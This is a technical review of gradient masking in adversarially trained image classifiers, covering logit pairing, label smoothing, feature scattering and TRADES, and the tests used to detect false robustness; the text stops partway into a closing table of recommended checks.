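Adversarial training usually trains a model to predict the right label for every perturbed image. Some methods also train it to give similar outputs for the clean and perturbed versions of an image. If the output hardly changes anywhere within the perturbation budget, a confident correct prediction stays correct. But training compares the clean output only with the output at the point the attack reached, so a model can give similar outputs at those two points and a very different one elsewhere within the budget.

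### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, argued that ordinary adversarial training leaves out useful information. It teaches the model that a cat photograph and its perturbed copy belong to the same class, but not that these two images are more alike than photographs of two different cats. Their method attacks each image $x$ to get a perturbed image $\hat x$, and adds a penalty on the distance between the two lists of logits:

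$$\text{adversarial training loss} \;+\; \lambda\,\|z(x)-z(\hat x)\|_2^2 .$$

On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attack. The same training without the penalty reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. These figures come from targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the model choose one particular wrong class. Such attacks are easier to resist than those that can aim for any wrong class.

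The attacks also took at most ten steps of up to 2/255 each. Ten such steps move a pixel by at most 20/255, but the allowed range is 32/255 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end of its range can't reach the other.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 in the released evaluation code lowered the model's accuracy considerably. Under a targeted attack of up to 1,000 steps, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's target class. When the attacker could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%. An undefended network also has an accuracy of about zero at this budget, so the training had mainly made the attack slower. Plots of the loss support this, showing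 that it was lower and bumpier around some test images than in an ordinary network.

Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that their 27.9% came from other, unreleased models, so the experiment doesn't directly refute that figure. The released model was also trained with a classification loss on clean images only, and used attacked images only in the penalty, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended applying the classification loss to both.

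### Clean pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. With some Gaussian noise added to the images, both methods seemed to make models robust on handwritten digits. Kannan and colleagues had included clean logit pairing only as a control and were surprised by how well it did.

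They had reason to be surprised, because neither penalty compares an image with its perturbed copy. Both mainly keep the logits small and close together. Shrinking the logits doesn't by itself remove adversarial examples, but it allows more cancellation in the cross-entropy gradient, which may explain part of the apparent robustness.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained such models themselves and attacked them with increasing effort. They started with the usual PGD settings, then took 200 to 400 larger steps, and finally repeated the longer attack from many random starting points (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on the other data sets). These are the accuracies on 1,000 test images, in percent:

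| Data set and training method | Usual PGD | Longer attack | Many restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, clean pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, released adversarial pairing model | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
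| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

The CIFAR-10 accuracies are low partly because the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the standard. On both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the logit method is more accurate than adversarial training under the usual attack but less accurate under the strongest one.

The restarts mattered because the loss had many local maxima. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a high loss. Even if only one start in a thousand succeeds, 10,000 starts will almost certainly include a success. Estimating the gradients with SPSA did not solve the problem, since the squeezed MNIST model kept 54.1% accuracy under one run of SPSA, more than under one long run of PGD.

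Adversarial logit pairing held up better under attack than the two methods that need less computation when Mosbach and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. When half the training images were clean, adding the penalty raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. When all the training images were attacked, it changed accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points, respectively. The penalty may therefore only make up for the weaker training that clean images provide. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the gains reflected real robustness or a remaining distortion of the loss.

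### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is another way to keep the logits close together. The training target gives the correct class a probability of $1-s$ and divides the remaining $s$ equally among the $K-1$ wrong classes. Cross-entropy against this target is lowest when the model outputs exactly these probabilities. The correct logit is then higher than every wrong one by

$$\ln\frac{(1-s)(K-1)}{s}.$$

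With ten classes and $s=0.5$, the gap is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. With ordinary labels, the gap has no such limit, because increasing it always lowers the loss.

At this ideal output, all nine wrong classes have a probability of 0.056 and the same margin, so the attacker's cross-entropy gradient weights their nine directions equally, and these directions can cancel. The attack also starts from a cross-entropy of $\ln 2$, at the bottom of the range in which the prediction can be either right or wrong.

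Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, explain the masking differently. They argue that smoothing always shrinks the gradients that update the model, which leaves the loss flat near the training images. But the loss gradient with respect to the correct logit is the predicted probability minus the target. If that probability is 0.99, the gradient is 0.01 in size with an ordinary label and 0.49 with $s=0.5$. Smoothing therefore shrinks this gradient only when the probability is below the smoothed target or not far above it.

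Their experiments are more convincing than this proof. They built a training method, Mask-AT, to show how smoothing can produce false robustness. For each image, Mask-AT makes a large random move, takes one FGSM step and clips the result to the budget. In the most striking case, the random move was up to six times the budget. If the FGSM step has size $\epsilon$, the training attack is then mostly noise, because a third of the pixels end at the limit opposite to the one the gradient favours and the average movement in the gradient's direction is only $\epsilon/6$.

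Without smoothing, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 0% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with about 75% at $s=0.75$. The effect was much smaller when the training attack took ten steps instead of one, so smoothing seems to be most harmful with a weak training attack.

To expose the false robustness, Naseer and colleagues designed an attack that uses a second network with usable gradients as a guide. The attack searches for a perturbation that moves the defended model's output away from its output on the clean image and towards the second network's output on the perturbed image. A larger network trained with Mask-AT kept 72.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, but 29.7% under 50 steps of this guided attack. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 39.5% and 1.6%.

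### Feature scattering

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) combined label smoothing with an attack that uses no labels, in order to avoid label leaking. The attack perturbs a whole batch at once to move the images' features, here the logits, away from those of the clean batch.

The attack measures this movement with an optimal transport distance. The distance between a clean image and a perturbed one is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their logits. The distance between the two batches is the lowest total over all ways of matching clean images to perturbed ones, where an image may be matched partly to each of several others. From a random start, the program takes one signed gradient step of size $\epsilon$ to increase the distance between the batches. It then trains the model on the perturbed images using cross-entropy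 with label smoothing of 0.5.

Increasing the feature distance can move an image away from an error. For the cat photograph with logits (5, 3, 0), suppose that one perturbation gives (5, 0, 0) and another gives (4, 4.1, 0). The first increases the model's confidence in the correct class, and its cosine distance from the clean logits is 0.143. The second causes a misclassification, but its distance is only 0.033. If the attack compares the image only with its own perturbed copy, it will select the first.

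Zhang and Wang reported 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, compared with 44.9% for standard adversarial training. Their own results already gave reason to doubt the higher figure. In 100-step attacks, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered their model's accuracy from 68.6% to 60.6%, but raised that of the model with standard adversarial training by 0.6 points.

They tested for masking with adversarial examples made on other networks. Their model correctly classified 89.0% of the examples from an undefended network and 81.6% of those from another network trained with feature scattering. These results are weak evidence of robustness, because examples from undefended networks rarely fool any adversarially trained model, and attacks on a second network with the same masking produce poor examples.

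Naseer and colleagues attacked feature-scattering networks on three data sets. The last column gives the accuracy of a network with standard adversarial training, also with a smoothing of 0.5, under the guided attack. All figures are in percent:

| Data set | PGD-100, cross-entropy | PGD-100, margin | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | Guided attack | Standard training, guided attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
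| CIFAR-10 | 68.6 | 60.6 | 48.9 | 59.1 | 40.9 | 44.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.0 | 24.6 | 3.0 | 24.7 | 1.1 | 23.4 |
| SVHN | 25.7 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 65.7 | 19.0 | 46.3 |

Feature scattering is less robust than standard training on every data set. Changing the loss is enough to reveal this on CIFAR-100, where Auto-PGD left 44.8% accuracy with cross-entropy but only 3.0% with the DLR loss. This fits the account of label smoothing above, since cross-entropy adds up the directions for all 99 wrong classes while DLR follows the strongest. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack is stronger than the guided attack, leaving 36.65% accuracy when Ma and colleagues tested it.

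The overestimate for the SVHN network had a different main cause, a short attack. The network's accuracy under PGD fell from 60.6% with 10 steps to 25.7% with 100.

Naseer and colleagues call label smoothing the common cause of this false robustness, but an experiment by Zhang and Wang suggests that the choice of training attack also contributes. When they chose the training perturbation using the labels instead of the feature distance and kept everything else the same, accuracy under PGD-100 fell from 68.6% to 54.5%. Standard adversarial training and TRADES showed little masking even with a smoothing of 0.5. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 2.1 and 1.2 points lower under the guided attack than under PGD-100.

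### The TRADES objective

TRADES asks for similar outputs too, but its penalty comes from a theorem. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the robust error of a two-class model into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the model misclassifies. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can move to or across the decision boundary.

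The two parts can conflict. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches between positive and negative every $\epsilon$. A classifier that predicts every label correctly has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 1, because every input is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary. Labelling every input positive instead raises the natural error to 1/2 but lowers the robust error to 1/2. Zhang and colleagues wanted a method that lets the developer choose between the two goals.

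Let $f(x)$ be the model's score, whose sign is the prediction, and let $\phi$ be a calibrated surrogate loss with $\phi(0)\ge1$. Their bound is

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

Here $R_\phi$ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, a star marks the lowest possible value, and $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess surrogate loss into excess error. For the hinge loss, $\psi^{-1}$ is the identity. The second term is an upper bound on the boundary error. If a perturbation changes the prediction, $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs, so their product is negative and the loss is at least 1. The bound holds for any positive $\lambda$, and Zhang and colleagues proved that no better bound of this form holds for all data and all classifiers.

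For more than two classes, TRADES replaces the score product with a divergence between output probabilities. With $p(x)$ for the probabilities and KL divergence as the measure, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big].$$

The robustness weight $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$. Logit pairing uses one loss to choose the perturbation and another to penalise the change in logits, whereas TRADES uses the same divergence for both. Danskin's theorem therefore applies to the TRADES penalty if the attack is exact.

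The score product falls steadily as the perturbed score moves towards the other class, so exact maximisation of the loss finds a change of prediction whenever one exists. KL divergence lacks this property because it rises whichever way the perturbed score moves. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, and the allowed perturbations can change this to anything between 0.49 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.024 at 0.49, where the prediction is wrong, and 0.311 at 0.9. An exact TRADES attack therefore chooses 0.9, which makes the model more confident in the correct class, and misses the error at 0.49. With two classes, exact maximisation of cross-entropy always finds an error if one exists.

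The defender still has a guarantee if the maximum is exact and small. Pinsker's inequality says that the divergence is at least half the square of the $\ell_1$ distance between two distributions. A change of prediction requires an $\ell_1$ distance of at least the gap between the two highest clean probabilities. The prediction therefore can't change if

$$\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) < \tfrac12\,(p_{\text{first}}-p_{\text{second}})^2 .$$

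For the cat photograph, the two highest probabilities are 0.876 and 0.118, so any maximum below 0.286 proves that the prediction is stable.

### A gradient of zero at the start

The TRADES attack has no gradient at the clean image. With $p$ for the clean probabilities and $q$ for those at $x'$, the gradient of the divergence is

$$\nabla_{x'}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,\nabla_{x'} z_i .$$

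At $x'=x$ the two sets of probabilities are the same, so every term is zero. The divergence is also zero there, its lowest possible value. Zhang and colleagues point this out and start the attack from the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Their CIFAR-10 budget is 0.031, so the attack starts very close to the image.

The noise then determines the direction of the first step. With two classes, let $v$ be the gradient of the gap between the two logits and $\delta_0$ the initial noise. Near the clean image, the gradient of the divergence is approximately

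$$p_1p_2\,(v\cdot\delta_0)\,v .$$

The first gradient step widens the gap further if the noise widened it, and moves the input toward the decision boundary if the noise narrowed it. Each case occurs half the time, and the step has full size in both because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. In a linear two-class model, the attack continues in its initial direction, so half of the attacks never approach an error.

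Training can still reduce the model's sensitivity in this example, because penalising a wider gap also discourages large changes in the output. With more classes and a curved loss, later steps can correct a poor start. But the attack depends more on chance than an attack on cross-entropy, which normally has a usable gradient at the clean image.

The published TRADES results show no sign of severe masking. With $\beta=6$, a wide ResNet had 56.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD and 56.43% under 1,000-step PGD. Naseer and colleagues compared PGD with AutoAttack on TRADES networks trained without label smoothing. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 53.1% on CIFAR-10, from 27.9% to 25.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 60.9% to 56.8% on SVHN.

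### Unstable training runs

In 2024, Li and colleagues found that TRADES sometimes produces much larger gaps, even when another run with the same settings does not. Two of their runs on CIFAR-100 had these accuracies, in percent:

| Run | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | 24.4 | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| Unstable | 28.7 | 10.4 | 18.3 |

The unstable model has about half the robust accuracy of the regular one, but a developer who compares them with PGD-10 will choose the unstable one. Training several models and keeping the one with the highest PGD-10 accuracy makes this mistake more likely, because a single unstable run is enough to cause it.

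To count such failures, Li and colleagues called a run unstable if accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. This criterion detects models on which random search works much better than the gradient, but it can miss other kinds of overestimated robustness. For example, Naseer and colleagues' feature-scattering network for SVHN would not count as unstable, because Square Attack was weaker than PGD-10 on it. Yet longer gradient attacks lowered its accuracy by more than 30 points.

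The robustness weight had a large effect. With a batch size of 256, the results were:

| $\beta$ | Unstable runs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 |
| 6 | 0 of 10 |

Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made instability more likely, possibly because both make the parameter updates noisier. Instability was more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

The low values of $\beta$ are ordinary choices, since Zhang and colleagues recommended any value from 1 to 10. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-18, lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 1 raised accuracy on clean images from 81.7% to 87.0% and reduced accuracy under PGD-20 from 50.6% to 44.7%. A developer who wants better clean accuracy therefore has a reason to use the values at which Li and colleagues saw the most failures.

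Li and colleagues also tracked individual training runs. In an unstable run, the FOSC of the training attack suddenly spiked, meaning the attack was stopping at points where, to first order, it could still have increased the loss a lot. FOSC can't exceed $2\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, so a large spike requires large gradients. Saturation therefore fits the spike less well than a steep, uneven loss that the attack can't maximise in ten steps.

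Accuracy on the attacked training images then overtook accuracy on the clean ones. This resembles label leaking, although the TRADES attack never uses the label. The KL objective may explain this. When the model misclassifies a clean image, maximising the distance from this wrong output may push the image into the correct class. When the model is right but uncertain, the attack may make it more confident. If the attack corrects more images than it causes the model to misclassify, accuracy rises. Models make more mistakes on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which would give the attack more chances to correct them, but confirming this would require counting the corrected images.

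Some unstable runs later returned to normal by themselves. This differs from catastrophic overfitting in plain FGSM training, where Pan found that the training loss does almost nothing to push the weights back. The TRADES attack takes several steps from a new random start each time, so it may still find some of the high-loss points and allow training to reduce the loss there.

This instability need not contradict the more stable gradients that Dong and colleagues found in TRADES. They measured stability near a network's initial weights, whereas these spikes appear during training and only in some runs.

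### Adding noise when FOSC spikes

The spontaneous recoveries led Li and colleagues to propose a repair. They monitor FOSC during training and add Gaussian noise to the input images when it exceeds a threshold. This reduced the average robustness overestimation from 14.7 to 4.5 points, close to the 4.1-point gap in the regular run above. Noise also made the loss more nearly linear in one-step training, which may be why it helps here. The method adds noise only after a spike, so it does not change stable runs.

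A smaller gap is only useful if robust accuracy rises, since the gap also shrinks when a model loses accuracy under PGD-10. AutoAttack accuracy after the repair is therefore more important than the gap. The simplest alternatives are to raise $\beta$, use larger batches or a lower learning rate, or train the model again. All of them need a test that detects the failure, and retraining would rarely help at $\beta=1$, where every run in the table was unstable.

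Li and colleagues tested only one network architecture, so their failure rates may not apply to the wide ResNets that most competitive defences use. They saw almost no failures at $\beta=6$, the value used for the best-known TRADES results. But ten runs without a failure don't rule out a moderate risk. If each run had a 20% chance of being unstable, all ten would still be stable about 11% of the time.

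## Tests that reveal gradient masking

Li and colleagues could count the unstable TRADES runs because Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was much more effective than PGD on them. Comparing the two attacks is one of several tests for gradient masking, each of which detects only some kinds of masking.

### The five signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

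1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and also has the gradients. If the extra knowledge makes the attack worse, the gradients are misleading.
3. Unbounded attacks fall short of full success. With no limit on the change, the attacker could turn the cat photograph into a photograph of a dog, so adversarial examples certainly exist and the attack has missed them.
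4. Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. A useful gradient should be a better guide than chance.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. The larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one, so the best attack can't get worse.

Many papers on new defences report these five checks as evidence against masking. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, did so for a classifier with a second network that corrects its predicted labels. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) has a similar set of results. The table gives the accuracy left, in percent:

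| Check | Zhou and colleagues | Pixel reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step / many steps | 76.81 / 44.83 (40 steps) | 76.31 / 43.65 (20 steps) |
| Black-box / white-box | 70.13 / 44.83 | 59.17 / 43.65 |
| Unbounded attack | 0 | 0 |
| Random points tried per image | 100,000, no errors found | 100, no errors found |
| Budget of 8, 16, 32 and 64 (/255) | 44.83, 26.59, 14.66, 8.12 | 43.65, 10.70, 0.49, 0 |

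Neither defence shows any of the five signs, but some of these checks are easy to pass. Zhou and colleagues' 40-step attack moves each pixel by about 1.8/255 per step. If their one-step attack used the same step size, it covered less than a quarter of the perturbation budget and would have been weaker than the 40-step attack on almost any model. An FGSM step that used the full budget would be a fairer comparison.

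The unbounded check is similarly weak if PGD starts from a random point. With a budget of 255/255, that point is mostly noise, so the model will probably misclassify it before the first gradient step. Starting from the original image avoids this.

Random search is also a weak test, even with 100,000 points. Suppose a linear model gives equal weight to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The worst perturbation moves every value in the harmful direction. In a random perturbation most of the effects cancel, so the total is typically 1/96 as large. The best of 100 random points would have about 2.6% of the worst-case effect, and the best of 100,000 about 4.5%. Random search will therefore find errors only if they fill a sizeable part of the allowed perturbation set or the image is already close to the decision boundary.

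The main results of Zhou and colleagues include a warning sign of gradient masking that their five checks missed. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a change to the input that is small in straight-line distance, a network with standard adversarial training had 0.00% accuracy and theirs had 43.17%. They state a budget of 0.5 for this attack, but the 0.00% suggests that the size of the changes was not limited. If so, the attack failed to find a change that fooled their network on 43.17% of inputs, even though a change of any size was allowed. Under AutoAttack, their network was only 0.4 points more accurate than the standard one, which is within the variation between runs.

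### Masked models that pass

Ma and colleagues ran the first four checks on defences with imbalanced gradients. On the "sensible" defence, FGSM succeeded on 27.29% of images, PGD on 40.14%, transferred examples on 9.90% and the gradient-estimating attack SPSA on 37.90%. The unbounded attack succeeded on every image and random search on none. The defence passed all four checks, although its accuracy was about 26 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

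Naseer and colleagues also write that the defences they studied generally pass these tests. However, the choice of attacks to compare can determine whether a sign appears. On their feature-scattering network for CIFAR-100, Square Attack beat PGD on the cross-entropy loss but not PGD on the margin loss, so the second sign disappears when the developer changes the loss. Their guided attack still broke the network almost completely.

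*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, 2022) criticised the trend of using the five signs as a test that a defence must pass, but the practice has continued. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector does not mask its gradients, partly because white-box attacks had a strong effect and transferred attacks had almost none. However, transferred attacks also fail when the source and target models are too different, whether or not the target masks its gradients. The study leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work.

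### Checks on the gradient

The test that takes the least computation is to count the images whose gradient is exactly zero, which any gradient attack can do as it runs. This count detects the underflow described earlier. The convergence measure FOSC would miss it, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero. The count does not detect nonzero gradients that point in the wrong direction.

A finite-difference check tests whether the gradient is correct. It moves the image by a small distance $h$ in some direction $v$ and back, and compares the change in the loss with what the gradient predicts:

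$$\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h} \;\approx\; v\cdot\nabla_x L(x).$$

A large mismatch points to a programming error, a component with no usable derivative or a rounding problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an automated testing tool, cites work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that clean each image with a diffusion model before classifying it. They found that the software computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps, the kind of fault this check is good at finding.

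A finite-difference check with a small step does not detect a loss surface that is jagged at the scale of the budget. In the earlier example with the loss $1+\sin(\pi\delta)$ and a budget of 1, the slope at the original input is 3.142. A finite difference with $h=0.01$ gives 3.141, so the gradient passes, even though following it for a full step leaves the loss unchanged. The finite difference falls to 2 with $h=0.5$ and to 0 with $h=1$. Repeating the check at distances up to the full budget shows how far from the input the gradient still predicts the change in loss.

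An attack can also follow estimated gradients instead of exact ones. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, estimated gradients by shifting small groups of pixels and comparing the losses. On an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD left 53% accuracy with these estimates and 42% with exact gradients, so exact gradients gave the stronger attack. They then tested a ResNet-18 behind a small trainable network that alters the image slightly before classification. On this model, PGD left 88% accuracy with exact gradients and 5% with estimated ones. Every part of the model is differentiable, and checks found no numerical problems.

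That result is relevant to newer defences that present differentiability as a safeguard. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, place several small filters in front of a fixed classifier and train them to have gradients that point in different directions. Their stated aim is to give a noisy direction to an attacker who combines the gradients. This is close to the definition of masking, although they argue that the method avoids false robustness because it is fully differentiable. They report 74.30% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, but those attacks target the classifier without its filters, and the filters' training includes attacks of that kind. The relevant results are the gains they also report under attacks that take the filters into account.

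Another control replaces the gradient with random noise. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked ImageNet classifiers that first compress and reconstruct each image. With the Hyperprior compressor and a budget of 8/255, 400 steps of PGD left 79.2% accuracy with the true gradient and 78.7% with noise, so the gradient through the compressor worked no better than noise. When they computed gradients through a network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

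### Checks on the attack

Even with a usable gradient, an attack may stop too early. In a talk on the five signs, Carlini (2018) advised using more than 100 steps and perhaps 1,000. Räber and colleagues tested a compressor called CRDR, set to produce realistic images. Its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 24.4% after 10 steps to 10.9% after 50, 8.9% after 100 and 6.5% after 400. Most of their comparisons between defences use 10 steps, so they overstate how robust this compressor is. These figures illustrate the warning in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) that robustness evaluations are very sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation.

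Extra steps help if the attack is still making progress, and restarts help if it gets stuck in different places from different starting points. Neither helps much when the loss itself causes the attack to fail, so a developer should also compare attacks that use cross-entropy with attacks that use the margin loss.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six automatic alarms:

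| Indicator | It triggers when | Suggested repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable gradient | the gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | use a differentiable approximation |
| Unstable loss | the loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | average over random changes |
| Silent success | the attack passes an adversarial example but returns a different point that isn't one | return the best point |
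| Incomplete search | at least 1% of the attack's total progress comes in its last ten steps | take more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | the example fools a stand-in model but not the target | attack every part of the defence |
| Failed unbounded attack | the attack fails without a budget | change the loss |

The first two tests need only a few images and come before the main attack. The next three examine the completed attack, and the last is for attacks that still fail for no visible reason. Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used libraries.

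They re-evaluated seven defences with 100 images each. The accuracies are in percent, and the last column is for the repaired attack:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Diverse ensemble | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
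| Adversarial-example detector | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

At least one indicator triggered in every original evaluation. Defensive distillation saturates the probabilities, so cross-entropy fails and DLR succeeds. On the detector, DLR fails and cross-entropy succeeds, so it is worth running both losses. Pintor and colleagues chose these defences because earlier work had broken them, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect known failures. No indicator triggered on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, but two models are weak evidence about how often false alarms occur.

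The unbounded check also triggered on all six of the more recent robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested with Auto-PGD. For five of these models, the attack failed on two to five of ten images. Pintor and colleagues call the evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong. An attack with a huge budget can get stuck in regions that an attack limited to 8/255 never reaches, so some of these results may be false alarms. Räber and colleagues saw something similar at 16/255, where an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one.

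Failure under a larger attack budget also doesn't prove that robustness at a small budget is genuine. Räber and colleagues argue that such failure makes genuine robustness more likely. However, the "sensible" defence failed completely under an unbounded attack, and much of its apparent robustness still came from an attack failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

The unstable-loss indicator has a limitation similar to that of the finite-difference check. It samples points within a straight-line distance of 0.001, while an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a distance of up to 1.74, so it misses bumps in the loss that are wide compared with 0.001 but narrow compared with the budget. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator triggers.

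### Loss-surface plots

A loss-surface plot shows the loss on a grid spanned by two directions, often the attack's direction and one other. It can reveal bumps at the scale of the perturbation budget, which the local checks miss. Engstrom and colleagues' plots of the logit-pairing model are an example.

Räber and colleagues also computed the standard deviation of the loss over such a surface. It was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with CRDR set for low realism and 0.32 with high realism. They conclude that realism adds no masking, and the similar values for the two CRDR settings support this. But the loss varied about six times as much with the compressor as without it, and they accept that both settings may mask gradients to some degree. The standard deviation is a crude measure, since a smooth but steep slope also raises it.

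A plot of the loss surface around a CIFAR-10 image covers only two of the 3,072 input dimensions. A jagged surface is a good reason to distrust an attack, but adversarial examples may still exist in other directions if the surface looks smooth.

### Directions from another model

If a model's gradients are suspect, an attacker can get attack directions from another source. The simplest method is to create adversarial examples on a similar model with usable gradients, then test them on the defended model. Naseer and colleagues point out that these examples also contain noise specific to the other model, which weakens them. Their guided attack therefore attacks the defended model directly and uses the other model only as a guide. It also rescales the defended model's logits before computing cross-entropy.

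Much lower accuracy under this attack than under PGD is strong evidence of masking, and the attack also produces the adversarial examples that PGD missed. It needs no restarts and few steps, so it takes little enough compute to run as a routine check on a finished model. It depends on a guide that is free of masking and has weak points similar to the target's, so a failed attack is little evidence that the target is free of masking.

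If a defence adds a component in front of a classifier, an attacker can often do better by replacing only that component's gradient, as Räber and colleagues did with their imitation of the compressor. An attack designed for a particular defence is called adaptive.

### The limits of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines several of these ideas by using two losses, many steps and one gradient-free attack. RobustBench marks an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack reduces accuracy more than the three gradient attacks do. Pintor and colleagues note that this check can miss flawed evaluations, because searching without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

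Boytsov and colleagues defeated both kinds of attack by building ensembles of models with masked gradients and randomly choosing which model answered each query. The ensembles came close to the best published accuracy under AutoAttack, but their accuracy was almost zero under adaptive attacks that bypassed the masking component.

Masking disables the gradient attacks, and the ensemble's randomness disables Square Attack. Square Attack keeps a change if the loss improves, but here the loss may have improved only because a different model processed the input. Boytsov and colleagues also tested a random ensemble of three undefended ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, which kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack but only 2% under ordinary PGD. Randomness without masking did not defeat AutoAttack, which reduced the accuracy of random ensembles of three different adversarially trained networks to slightly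 below the individual networks' average under PGD.

AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness and recommends a version for random models. That version averages gradients over repeated queries but leaves out Square Attack, so it has no protection against masking. RobustBench does not accept random models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one and publish the result.

### What to run during and after training

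Checks run during training must use little compute. Counting zero gradients adds almost none, and neither does comparing accuracy on attacked and clean training images if the program already evaluates both. Running FGSM and PGD-10 on 500 validation images takes 11 gradients per image. FGSM alone is not a reliable check, as catastrophic overfitting shows, and Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* also advises against relying on it.

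PGD-10 alone is not enough either, given the TRADES runs of Li and colleagues. The full Square Attack on 1,000 images takes up to 5 million forward passes, about as many as nine epochs of PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10. A version with 200 images and 500 queries per image takes at most 100,000, less than a fifth of an epoch. This smaller version will detect only severe masking, because the attack is weaker and an accuracy near 50% measured on 200 images has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

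*Auto-ART* concludes that no single procedure yet covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems. The following order suits image classifiers without random components. The 8-point limits are rules of thumb from Pan and from Li and colleagues.

| Order | Test | Result that should stop the work | What it points to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
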